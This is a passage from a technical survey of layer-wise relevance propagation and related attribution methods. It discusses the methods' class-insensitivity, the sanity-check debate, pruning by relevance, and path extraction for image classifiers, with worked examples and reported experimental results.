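Explanations based on hidden units depend on the class more in some layers than in others. In the last hidden layer, a unit's relevance is its share of the logit, so it still depends on the class. Explanations for different classes become more similar as relevance propagates back toward the input, and they are most similar in the early layers, where the ranking of units may hardly change from one class to another.

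The type of layer matters too. Fully connected layers mix relevance from the whole image. Convolutional layers mix it only between neighbouring positions, so the pattern across channels at one position can become fixed while the distribution across the image still varies. This is a problem for ranking channels, because a channel's total can then change between classes only if relevance moves between positions.

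Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, observed the same loss when they started from hidden units instead of classes. They chose eight active units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and used LRP to find which parts of a toyshop photograph each unit responded to. The eight heatmaps looked nearly identical.

Allowing some negative relevance does not necessarily solve the problem, since α = 2 also fails. With α = 5 and β = 4, the convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisy. The basic rule did not converge. DeepLIFT also avoids convergence, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as it propagates them back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues processed the two separately, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that this interaction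 is what prevents convergence.

The composite described earlier, with the basic or epsilon rule near the output and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, is a partial remedy. On VGG-16, randomising the weights does change its maps, but mainly in the brightness of each region. Sixt and Landgraf explain that if the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the upper layers can only rescale the map on an 8 × 8 grid, while the detail inside each cell stays fixed. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole image. In both networks, this criticism does not apply to the scores of the last convolutional layer's channels, because the positive-only rule is used only below them.

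### Objections to the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and got conflicting results from two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than gradient-based methods in the randomisation test, but clearly better when the researchers blurred the most relevant patches. They attribute the conflict to flaws in the randomisation test.

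Binder and colleagues proved that, among explanations that aren't negatively correlated, the similarity scores SSIM and rank correlation are lowest for maps with no correlation. Random noise therefore gets the best possible result, because lower similarity counts as better. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so a gradient-based map may change a lot partly because it was unreliable to begin with.

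The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of upper weights can make the lake relevant. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of inputs to a unit has activations at least ten times as strong as those of another group of the same size, then by their theorem, random weights make the weaker group contribute more at most about 3% of the time. Networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, can preserve even more. Randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 left its logits strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar.

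Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the task. Even guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

None of this is a defence of the positive-only rule. The rank-one argument does not depend on SSIM, and explaining a different class does not change any weights. Good results on removal tests are not a defence either, because a map that marks the main object for every class will usually do well when that object is the predicted class. Binder and colleagues' own demonstration on VGG-16 used the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a gamma rule that weakened with depth, which is very different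 from using the positive-only rule in every layer.

### Contrastive relevance propagation

Gu and colleagues tried to recover the lost class information by subtraction. Their method, contrastive LRP, computes one map for the target class and another for its competitors, starting both with the same total relevance. It subtracts the second map from the first and sets negative results to zero. To build the competing map, the method either divides the score equally among all other classes or reverses the signs of the target class's weights in the last layer.

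In pictures of zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP highlighted both animals for either class, while contrastive LRP highlighted only the animal that matched the class. Contrastive LRP also separated most of the eight hidden units in the toyshop example, such as one that responded mainly to a toy lion and another to a gorilla. Covering the patch ranked most important for a unit by contrastive LRP usually lowered that unit's activation more than covering the other units' patches did.

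The gains on a simple removal test were smaller. Gu and colleagues replaced a 9 × 9 pixel patch around the most relevant point with average values and measured how much the class score fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| LRP | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.18 | 0.45 |

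Guided backpropagation did best on VGG-16 despite failing the randomisation test, which again shows how little a removal test reveals about class.

Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not stop the convergence. In the example network, subtracting class B's positive-only map from class A's leaves 8% of the relevance, all of it on x2. In a deeper network, the remainder could be a tiny difference between two nearly equal maps. Contrastive LRP is therefore useful for telling classes apart, but it does not show how much each input or unit contributed.

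Gu and colleagues argued instead that the maps look alike because the same units are active whichever class one explains. This cannot be the whole reason, because in the example network the basic rule uses the same active units but gives the two classes very different maps.

### The deep Taylor defence

Montavon and colleagues used deep Taylor decomposition to justify the positive-only rule. Sixt and Landgraf found that, depending on the choice of roots, this theory either reduces to a gradient method or permits almost any explanation. The theory therefore cannot rule out a method whose maps hardly depend on the class.

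Leila Arras and colleagues had tested explanations on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes, and found that the positive-only rule highlighted the objects each question was about particularly well. Sixt and Landgraf also re-examined this apparent success, training a similar network that answered 93% of the questions correctly and comparing 1,000 maps. The maps changed when the researchers asked a different question, but not visibly when they explained a wrong answer to the same question. The network combines the question with the image features before its upper layers, so a new question changes the activations that relevance passes through. A map can thus mark the right object without explaining why the network chose its answer.

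### Recent results and the rules that survive

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) reopened the dispute over the cause in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that rules which filter out negative terms make the map resemble the input, and that random weights preserve this resemblance. As evidence against the rank-one account, they deleted most of the upper weights of VGG-16 instead of randomising them, and the maps changed markedly. This shows that the convergence is incomplete, but they kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, which probably confined the relevance to a few positions. Sixt and colleagues had already noted that convolutional layers mix positions slowly.

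Another of their experiments fits the rank-one account well. Starting from only the strongest or only the weakest active units in a high layer gave almost the same map, as expected if the starting point hardly matters. This result also counts against Binder and colleagues' view that strong activations explain the similarity. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show what input information the network used but not how important each part was, which is a weaker claim than relevance propagation was meant to support.

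Zimmermann and Loho (2026) see non-negative weights as an advantage. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, they split a trained network into two networks with non-negative weights, so that subtracting one output from the other gives the original output, and applied LRP to both. On VGG-16, the most relevant point fell on the object more often than with the ordinary gamma rule, and the maps were the most stable of those compared when the input changed slightly. But they scored worse than a random map on two removal tests. None of these tests measures whether the maps depend on the class or the upper layers, so the results do not rebut the rank-one argument.

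The epsilon and gamma rules do better on the randomisation test than the positive-only rule. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised all convolutional and fully connected layers and compared the rankings of absolute scores before and after. On ResNet-50, the rank correlation was about 0.25 for both rules, close to that of integrated gradients. On VGG-16, the epsilon rule kept the most similarity of the methods tested, but its correlation of 0.34 is still far below the 1 of an unchanged map. Some similarity is also expected because the comparison ignores signs.

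The results of randomisation tests can depend on the choice of similarity score. In a test on 28 images, *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 between its own explanations before and after randomisation, but a rank correlation of −0.16. Smooth maps can have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the image patches quite differently. The cosine values that Sixt and colleagues report are therefore not conclusive on their own, but the matrix argument and the comparison between classes support the same conclusion.

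The criticism is decisive against using the positive-only rule, or α = 2 with β = 1, throughout a deep network to explain why one class won. It does not invalidate the basic rule or DeepLIFT, though the basic rule is still noisy in deep networks. The epsilon rule also appears to be unaffected. The gamma rule becomes more vulnerable as γ grows, because it approaches the positive-only rule, but no general threshold is known. A composite is defensible down to the last layer that gets its relevance from the basic or epsilon rule, but suspect below it. Anyone interpreting a particular hidden layer can check it by explaining a second class on the same input. If the ranking of units barely changes, it is of little use for explaining why the network preferred one class to the other.

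## Sparsity and faithfulness across many inputs

Rankings of hidden units differ between inputs as well as between classes. Identifying which units a network uses for a whole class, or which it does not need, therefore requires combining many per-input explanations. The combined explanation can be less faithful and much less sparse than the individual ones.

### Averaging relevance

In the two-class version of the example network, b1 is the logit of class A and b2 is the logit of class B. The network chooses A for the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2). It chooses B for (1, 0), where a1 and a2 are both 1. The table shows the relevance of the first-layer units for the chosen class under the basic rule, followed by three kinds of average.

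| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (2, 1), class A, logit 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| Input (1, 2), class A, logit 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1, 0), class B, logit 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average signed relevance | 4.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute relevance | 4.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Average share of the logit | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The signed average gives both a2 and a3 a score of zero, because a2's relevance against class A cancels its relevance for class B. But setting a3 to zero leaves all three decisions unchanged, whereas setting a2 to zero switches the decision for (1, 0) from class B to class A, as the class A logit rises from 1 to 2 and the class B logit falls from 2 to 1. The average absolute relevance correctly ranks a2 above a3, but only if one takes absolute values before averaging, since the absolute value of a2's signed average is still zero.

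Achtibat and colleagues found opposite signs of this kind in VGG-16, among four channels that all respond to buttons or keys. Two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control" and negative relevance for "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts had the reverse. A signed average over both classes could make all three look unimportant, although the network seems to use them to tell the classes apart. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but a lot for "typewriter keyboard". An average over laptops and remote controls would miss its importance even if it used absolute values.

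The positive-only rule avoids this cancellation, but in the example it does so only by ignoring a2's effect on class A.

Averages also give more weight to inputs with large logits. Dividing each explanation by its logit gives all inputs equal weight. In the example, a2 then has a positive average, because its relevance scores for the first and third inputs, now −20% and 50% of the logit, no longer cancel. With other numbers, these shares could cancel instead.

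### Combining lists of units

Another approach is to choose which units to keep for each input separately and then combine the lists. If we keep every unit with nonzero relevance, we keep a1 and a2 for the first and third inputs and only a1 for the second.

The union contains a1 and a2, which together reproduce all three decisions. The intersection omits a2, the unit that separates the classes. With a1 alone, b1 is always twice b2, so the network assigns all three inputs to class A.

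A compromise is to compute how often each unit appears, here 100%, 67% and 0% of the time, and keep the units above some threshold. This frequency does not reflect how much relevance a unit receives, and a high threshold removes units that are decisive only for a rare kind of input.

The union of the units kept by many explanations can be dense even if each explanation keeps only a few. Suppose a layer has 100 units and each explanation keeps 10 of them. Five are the same for every input, and the other five are chosen at random from the remaining 95. Two explanations together keep about 15 units, ten keep about 45, and fifty keep about 94. The share of units in a union is therefore meaningful only if the number of inputs is also given.

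The usual measure of overlap between two explanations is intersection over union, the number of units that both keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. Averaging this over all pairs of inputs in a class gives the class overlap. In the layer of 100 units, two explanations share about 5.3 of 14.7 units, an overlap of 0.36. If the ten units in each explanation were random, the overlap would be about 0.05. Chance overlap rises with the share of units kept, reaching about 0.33 when each explanation keeps half, so a high overlap between dense explanations may mean little. It is also useful to compare pairs from different classes, because if their overlap is just as high, the shared units are not specific to the class.

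Even when overlap is low, a few explanations may cover most inputs. In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) grouped similar activation patterns in a digit classifier and found that four sequences of groups, corresponding to four ways of writing a zero, covered 97.3% of the zeros. A class like this has several good explanations, and averaging them could produce a poor one.

Transfer measures whether a ranking built on some inputs works on others. A convenient scale divides the transferred ranking's advantage over a random ranking by the advantage of the inputs' own rankings:

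transfer = (transferred score − random score) / (own score − random score)

A value of 1 means nothing was lost, and 0 means the transferred ranking is no better than chance. In the example, the two class A inputs give a2 an average relevance of −0.5, the lowest of the three units. Removing a2 first does not harm class A, but it changes the only class B decision.

### One ranking for a whole test set

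To measure faithfulness across inputs, one ranks the units once, ablates them in that order for every test input, and records the accuracy or average class score after each step. The ranking should come from inputs outside the test set, so that the test also measures how well it transfers to new inputs.

Correct explanations of individual inputs do not guarantee a sparse or faithful explanation of the whole class. Suppose a class has ten hidden units, each of which alone determines the decision for a different tenth of the inputs. Each per-input explanation correctly identifies one unit, and ablating that unit always changes the decision. Averaged over the class, however, the ten units have equal relevance. The participation number rises from 1 to 10, and ablating the first unit in any fixed ranking changes only 10% of the decisions.

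A fixed ranking can also look better than it is. If the test set contained only class A inputs, keeping a1 alone would give 100% accuracy, because the pruned network always predicts A. A test of a class-specific subnetwork must therefore include inputs from other classes.

Averaging scores across inputs can improve faithfulness because errors that vary randomly from input to input tend to cancel. A rule with noisy per-input scores may therefore still produce a good overall ranking.

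### Pruning by relevance

Much of the evidence on hidden units comes from pruning, which permanently removes units to make a network smaller. Removing the least relevant units first is also a version of the removal test described earlier, with accuracy in place of the class score. Pruning for compression has to work for the whole data set, but pruning can also be used for a single explanation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) removes the units that contribute least to one prediction before computing its heatmap.

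Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) used relevance for this purpose in *Pruning by Explaining*. They started each backward pass with a relevance of 1 for the correct class, which gave all reference inputs equal weight, and applied the positive-only rule in every layer. In their image classifiers, they repeatedly removed the 5% of filters with the least relevance and recomputed the scores. Because the later rankings come from a partly pruned network, this is not strictly a test of one fixed ranking.

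Their experiments tested how much a ranking depends on the reference inputs, using small networks with 3,000 hidden units that classified points in a plane. With ten reference points per class, LRP rankings from two different reference sets shared 93% to 94% of their 250 most relevant units (an intersection over union of 0.86 to 0.89). For the "Taylor" criterion, which estimates each unit's effect on the training loss, the overlap was only 46% to 51%. The complete LRP rankings agreed much less than the top 250 units did, with rank correlations of about 0.15.

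Pruning by weight size preserved accuracy on the training data about as well as pruning by LRP, but it kept very different units. On two of the three data sets, the two methods' top 250 units overlapped by only 8% to 9%, the amount expected by chance. Successful pruning therefore shows that a set of units is sufficient, but not that it is the only sufficient set.

On image classifiers, LRP's advantage was clearest without fine-tuning (further training after each removal of filters). With fine-tuning and 55% of the filters removed, VGG-16's scene-recognition accuracy was 84.0% under LRP and 82.1% to 83.0% under the other criteria. On tasks with three ImageNet classes and no fine-tuning, LRP's lead over the Taylor criterion reached 9.6 percentage points on VGG-16 and 61.8 on ResNet-18. The results without fine-tuning are better evidence about the original network because fine-tuning, like retraining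 tests, changes the network being evaluated.

*Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) ranked the units once, by relevance averaged over ten reference images per class, and did no fine-tuning, so its experiment tests a fixed ranking. It set the lowest-ranked units to zero and measured accuracy at 20 pruning levels. The main comparison used three-class ImageNet tasks and 20 random seeds. The table gives the largest share of units each method could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy, with an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points.

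| Network and units | Optimised LRP | LRP chosen for faithful heatmaps | Positive-only LRP | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, channels | 26% | 23% | 21% | 7% | 6% |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation, channels | 28% | 23% | 17% | 16% | 5% |
| ResNet-18, channels | 41% | 40% | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| ResNet-50, channels | 45% | 45% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| Vision transformer, linear-layer units | 57% | 51% | 48% | 33% | 26% |
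| Vision transformer, attention heads | 66% | 51% | 44% | 39% | 47% |

The optimised version had an advantage, since the researchers chose its rules based on pruning performance. But other versions of LRP also did much better than random removal on the convolutional networks, so their average relevance contains information about which channels matter.

The resulting subnetworks are not very sparse. Even for three classes, the convolutional networks had to keep 55% to 74% of their channels. When the task included all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 with batch normalisation could lose only a few percent of their channels before accuracy fell noticeably. We would expect this if different classes need different units, since the set of units needed would grow as classes are added, though a better ranking might find smaller subnetworks.

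These figures are compatible with the 3.7 filters that Dhamdhere and colleagues had to ablate on average to change a decision, since breaking a decision can take far fewer units than supporting it. The number of filters needed also depends on the difficulty of the task. Yeom and colleagues reported removing more than 99% of the convolutional filters without fine-tuning when the network only had to tell cats from dogs.

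The transformer results show why a random baseline is necessary. Removing attention heads according to the positive-only ranking eliminated 44% of them with little loss of accuracy, but random removal reached 47%. The network apparently has many heads it doesn't need, and the ranking did not help find them.

Propagation rules also perform differently on hidden units than on heatmaps, so a faithfulness result for input features cannot be assumed to hold for hidden units. The epsilon rule gives noisy heatmaps in deep networks, but Hatefi and colleagues found that using it in all convolutional layers worked well for pruning. On the transformer, it allowed them to remove 49% of the linear-layer units and 64% of the heads. They suggest that gradients are less noisy in intermediate layers and that summing a channel's scores removes more of the noise. An LRP composite that gives faithful heatmaps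 for the same transformer allowed only 51% of the heads to be removed, barely better than random.

Hatefi and colleagues got the best results by first removing units with relevance near zero, rather than those with the most negative relevance. A unit with negative relevance for one class often supports another, so removing it is risky when the network must separate several classes. However, they averaged relevance before taking absolute values, so a unit like a2, whose positive and negative relevance cancel, would still be among the first removed.

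They also checked whether a pruned transformer still relied on the same parts of the image. In a task with two breeds of corgi, the heatmaps lost background features, such as a cat beside the dog, before the corgi's own features. Changes in the heatmaps correlated at 0.99 with the loss of confidence. Comparing heatmaps is more informative than measuring accuracy alone, because accuracy could stay high even if the pruned network used different evidence.

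Reference inputs from one class can be misleading if the pruned network has to recognise others. Achtibat and colleagues found a VGG-16 channel that responded to watermarks in pictures of safes, whistles, can openers and several other objects. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it to stop the network from relying on watermarks could also affect how well it recognises those features. *Explainability* (2021), a paper on detecting faults in chemical plants, restricted its reference inputs further by averaging relevance only over correctly classified training samples before removing input features. This keeps the network's mistakes out of the ranking, but units that matter mainly for difficult inputs may score too low.

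Results also depend on the quantity being explained. The Taylor criterion did badly in the experiments of Yeom and colleagues, but the epsilon rule, which is close to gradient times activation, did well in those of Hatefi and colleagues. This may be partly because the training loss hardly changes once a network is confident, while the logit still does. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in language models that reason step by step. Explaining the answer token gave a saturated signal, and pruning by that signal destroyed the models' reasoning accuracy while barely affecting perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The effects of single units also cancelled out, so the study could not locate importance in groups smaller than about 100 neurons.

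One can measure ablation effects and average them across inputs, without using propagation rules. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks attention heads by the expected increase in loss when each one is masked. This takes a separate run for each head and can still miss interactions between heads.

### Brain signals: individual and global rankings

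*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, 2026) compared individual and global rankings on the same network, a transformer for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The network used four seconds of signal to predict which fist, left or right, a person was closing or imagining closing. The comparison used the best of five training runs and 596 test recordings from 64 electrodes.

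For each recording, the researchers added up each electrode's relevance over time, replaced the ten most relevant electrodes one by one with an average signal, and computed the AOPC. They then repeated the test using the same electrode order for all recordings, taken from the combined relevance map.

| Ranking | AOPC, LRP | AOPC, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each recording | 0.804 | 0.340 |
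| Same for all recordings | 0.393 | 0.096 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.052 |

On the transfer scale, the global LRP ranking kept 45% of the individual rankings' advantage over chance, compared with 15% for gradient times input. The LRP results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.815, about twice the mean, so the global ranking probably worked poorly for many recordings.

The 45% is only a rough estimate, because the two LRP rankings differed in more than their scope. This network has a single logit, which is positive for one side and negative for the other. The individual rankings accounted for the sign of the decision, but the global ranking used the absolute values of the combined map. If an electrode supported both decisions, its positive and negative relevance could have cancelled in that map. Multiplying each explanation by the sign of its logit before combining them would prevent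 this. However, the global ranking may also have looked better than it would on new recordings, because its map came from the same recordings as the test.

Signs also caused a problem in comparing training runs. In a separate task, detecting heartbeats from the EEG, all five runs produced the same relevance pattern, but with every sign reversed in some runs. Averaging the signed values over runs could have cancelled out a pattern that all the networks shared. For the other tasks, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues therefore compared electrodes across runs using absolute values, scaled so that each run counted equally.

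They also trained new networks to check the importance of ten electrodes near brain areas that control the face. Average accuracy, balanced between left and right, was 66.4% with all electrodes, 63.5% with only those ten, and 58.4% without them. Those ten electrodes therefore carry much of the usable information. But like other retraining tests, this one provides stronger evidence about the data than about the original network.

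### Single-cell models: relevance from other cells

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more strictly in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ranking genes using relevance from independent sets of cells. Their network predicts how a cell's gene activity changes after an intervention on one of 128 genes. The data were simulated, so the researchers knew which genes regulated which others.

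The network processes cells in sets of 64. Each prediction can depend on the whole set, so the researchers computed relevance in two ways. Same-cell relevance includes only the genes of the cell that corresponds to the prediction, while all-cell relevance adds up contributions from every cell in the set.

Masking the most relevant genes first changed the predictions more than masking the least relevant first. The difference between the areas under the two curves was 0.491 for same-cell relevance and 0.508 for all-cell relevance, whereas a random ranking would give about 0. So the rankings also applied to other cells. The test did not include rankings computed from the masked cells themselves, so it does not show how much faithfulness was lost in the transfer.

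The same researchers tested LRP cell by cell on three networks that identify cell types. With the better of two sets of rules for each network, the differences between the curves were 1.28, 1.09 and 5.14, again compared with about 0 for random rankings. These numbers measure changes in a logit, so they cannot be compared with the 0.491 and 0.508.

Including all cells gave no clear advantage in matching the simulated regulatory relationships either. This may be because the simulated cells in each condition came from the same distribution and may have differed less than photographs or EEG recordings do. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that aggregation is harmless in general.

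A ranking can also transfer well because some features matter for nearly every prediction. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they looked for the direct targets of each perturbed gene, using knowledge of only a few strongly affected genes. Relevance found more true targets than it would have with randomly chosen ones. But it did not match the true regulatory network significantly better than rewired networks in which each gene kept the same number of connections. The scores favoured strongly responding genes but did not separate direct targets from the rest.

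## Extracting paths by keeping the largest contributions

Relevance propagation gives every unit a score, so getting a short list of important units requires a cutoff. Path-extraction methods build this cutoff into the explanation by returning a subnetwork that either includes or excludes each unit or connection. Two of these methods work directly with the backward contributions described earlier. Both are based on the software engineering practice of tracing which parts of a program run on a given input.

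### The effective path

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, introduced the effective path. The procedure works backward from the output:

1. Keep the output unit of the predicted class.
2. For each kept unit, rank its inputs by their contributions (activation times weight).
3. Keep the fewest inputs whose contributions add up to at least a fraction θ of the unit's value, along with the connections they came through.
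4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the newly kept units until the input layer.

In the example network with θ = 0.8, the inputs to the logit must contribute at least 5.6 of its 7. Unit b1 contributes 5 and b2 contributes 2, so the path must include both. For b1, a1 contributes 6, which exceeds the required 4. For b2, the requirement is 3.2 and a1 contributes only 3, so the path also includes a2, which contributes 1. Unit a1 then requires both network inputs, and a2 requires x1. The path contains every hidden unit except the silent a3, and 8 of the network's 13 connections. With θ = 0.5, one input is enough at each step, and the path shrinks to the chain x1, a1, b1.

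At θ = 0.8 the path includes a2, even though a2's net relevance is −0.5, because the path keeps the connection through which a2 raised b2 and drops the one through which a2 lowered b1. Effective paths drop such negative connections in every ReLU network. Hidden activations are never negative, so a connection with a negative weight can only lower the unit above it, and the smallest set of connections that reaches a positive target never includes one. The effective path therefore shows only the evidence in favour of each kept unit.

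Running only the kept connections changes the logit. At θ = 0.8, a2 rises from 1 to 2, b1 from 5 to 6 and b2 from 4 to 5, which gives a logit of 8.5 instead of 7. At θ = 0.5, the remaining chain gives a logit of 4, or 57% of the original. The threshold applies to each unit separately, so losses can accumulate from layer to layer. Without biases, the kept connections are guaranteed to preserve only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the logit across three layers at θ = 0.5, and almost none of it across sixteen.

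In convolutional networks, Qiu and colleagues treat each position in a channel as a separate unit. The fractions they keep are therefore fractions of positions or connections, and cannot be compared directly with fractions of channels.

### The critical decision path

In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) run LRP and then select a critical decision path. In each layer, they keep the units with the largest positive relevance until their total relevance exceeds a fraction α of the explained logit.

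With the basic rule and α = 0.8, the relevance scores of the kept neurons must total more than 5.6 in every layer of the example. This requires both b1 and b2 (5 and 2) in the second hidden layer, only a1 (7.5) in the first hidden layer, and both x1 and x2 (4 and 3) in the input layer. The path leaves out a2, which the effective path includes at the same threshold. At α = 0.5, both methods give the path consisting of x1, a1 and b1.

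The effective path and the critical decision path differ over a2 because they apply the threshold to different quantities. The effective path includes a2 because it supplied a quarter of b2's value, even though b2 supplied only 2 of the logit's 7. The critical decision path uses a unit's total relevance, which combines all its effects on the output, including those that cancel.

This has a cost, because the critical decision path selects units separately in each layer and does not record connections. A unit may owe most of its relevance to units that the path left out, so the kept units need not form connected chains. The effective path always does. (Neither is a path in the strict sense of one unit per layer, since both usually keep several.)

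The critical decision path also depends on the propagation rule. At α = 0.95, a1 alone still passes the threshold under the basic rule. Under the positive-only rule, its relevance is 6.5, just short of the required 6.65, so the path must also include a2.

### Ablating the path and the rest of the network

Xie and colleagues tested their paths on the training images of five image classifiers. For each image, they set all the units on its path to zero and checked whether the predicted class changed, then did the same with all the other units. The table shows the results for α = 0.8. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 of small photographs and SVHN of house numbers.

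| Network and data | Share of units on the path | Predictions changed, path set to zero | Predictions changed, other units set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 100% | 1.5% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 29.6% | 100% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 51.9% | 99.8% | 13.9% |

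The last column is the stronger evidence, because it would be surprising if a random 13.3% of VGG-16's units could preserve 98.5% of its predictions. Removing an eighth or more of every layer might change most predictions regardless of which units were removed, and the test had no comparison with random units.

Two features of the test make this result easier to achieve. Some of the removed units presumably already output zero, so setting them to zero changed nothing. Others had negative relevance, and removing evidence against the predicted class tends to preserve the prediction, just as it can improve a sufficiency score.

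A finer test divided each path into fifths by relevance and removed one fifth at a time. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, removing the most relevant fifth changed 97.9% of predictions and removing the least relevant fifth changed 22.6%. The effect declined steadily from the most relevant fifth to the least in all five networks, so the relevance scores contain useful information about the order of units within the path, which is lost if we record only which units are in it.

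The effect varied widely. In the 12-layer network, removing the most relevant fifth changed only 9.1% of predictions, although removing the whole path changed all of them. In the MNIST network, removing even the least relevant fifth changed 49%. A unit's place on the path therefore does not show whether the decision depends on that unit alone or only on a large group that includes it.

Qiu and colleagues ran a simpler test of the effective path by deactivating parts of it. Accuracy dropped as soon as they began, which they took as a sign that the path is representative. They give no figures and no comparison with deactivating other connections. The result suggests that the path is necessary for the network's accuracy, but not that it is sufficient on its own.

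### Merging the paths of many images

An in-or-out list is easy to combine across inputs. Qiu and colleagues took the union of the effective paths of all correctly classified training images in a class, and also merged the paths of the whole training set. At θ = 0.5, the overall path contained the following shares of each network's connections:

- LeNet: 13.8%
- VGG-16: 17.2%
- AlexNet: 20.5%
- ResNet-50: 22.2%
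- Inception-v4: 41.7%

These shares look small for unions over entire training sets, since the union of many short lists can quickly fill a layer. This is partly because they count connections rather than hidden units. In the example at θ = 0.5, the path contains 23% of the connections but 40% of the hidden units.

The exclusion of negative weights also limits the union. Merging the example's paths for the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) at θ = 0.8 gives 10 of the 13 connections, and the missing three are the ones with negative weights. Inputs to the first layer can be negative, but in later layers no additional image could add such a connection. If about half of a network's weights are negative, the merged path can contain only about half of the connections. Inception-v4's 41.7% would then be close to the maximum, while LeNet's 13.8% would be well below it. So the merged paths are sparse partly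 because of the networks themselves and partly because of how the method defines a path.

Qiu and colleagues also compared the merged paths of different classes. In LeNet, which classifies digits, the average overlap between two classes was about 0.5, measured as intersection over union. The digit 1 overlapped least with the others, at about 0.35, while 5 and 8 had the highest overlap, at 0.6. Qiu and colleagues call this "path specialization", but the paths are only partly distinct, since an overlap of 0.5 between two equally large paths means that each shares two-thirds of its connections with the other.

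Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, found an average overlap of 0.36 between the paths of ten ImageNet classes in AlexNet, and 0.61 between those of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in ResNet-18. They attribute the difference to the greater similarity of the CIFAR-10 classes. They also found that a class path nearly stopped growing after about 100 images. These comparisons do not establish that a path depends on the class being explained. Testing that would require explaining two classes on the same image.

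### Clustering paths within a class

Xie and colleagues merged their paths more selectively. They represented each training image by a list of ones and zeros marking the units on its path, then used k-means clustering to divide each class into groups with similar paths. Within each group, they kept only the units that appeared in more than a fraction β of the paths.

This can make the merged path smaller than the individual ones. For the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, individual paths at α = 0.7 contained 20.9% of the units. With seven groups per class and β = 0.9, the merged paths contained 5.4%, yet setting all other units to zero changed only 1.6% of predictions.

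Clustering helped most when β was high. In AlexNet with β = 0.9 and one merged path per class, removing the units outside the path changed 37.6% of predictions. Using seven groups per class reduced this to 19.0%, although the paths were only slightly larger. A single path per class apparently omitted units the network needed to classify some kinds of image.

Xie and colleagues kept only 5.4% of the network, whereas the convolutional networks in the pruning results described earlier had to keep more than half of their channels even for three classes. But Xie and colleagues used an easier test. They tested each merged path only on the images from which they had built it, all of which the network had assigned to the same class, so a subnetwork that always predicted that class would pass. The paths may describe what a class has in common, but they do not show that 5.4% of the network is enough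 to classify images.

The groups may reveal variation within a class. In the MNIST network, paths in the same group overlapped by 0.71 on average, while paths from different groups of the same digit overlapped by 0.38, about as much as paths of different digits (0.39). One group contained fours that looked like nines. Some difference between the groups is inevitable, because k-means groups similar paths together. The groups were probably also very unequal in size, with most images of a digit sharing one pattern and the exceptions forming a few smaller groups. The average overlap within a whole class was 0.63, so if the averages give every pair equal weight, about three-quarters of the pairs within a class must have been two paths from the same group.

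### What adversarial images reveal about paths

Qiu and colleagues developed the effective path mainly to detect adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make the network predict the wrong class. They measured how much of an image's path lay inside the merged path of its predicted class. In LeNet, this share was close to 100% for normal test images and lower for most adversarial ones.

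For larger networks, they computed this share layer by layer and repeated it for the second-ranked class, which is often the correct one for an adversarial image. They then combined the shares with a linear model. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random normal one (0.5 is chance). On attacks designed to produce any wrong class, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 for LeNet, mostly 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50. The detector generally outperformed an earlier one based on learned gates, and extracting a path from AlexNet took 1.4 seconds instead of 106.

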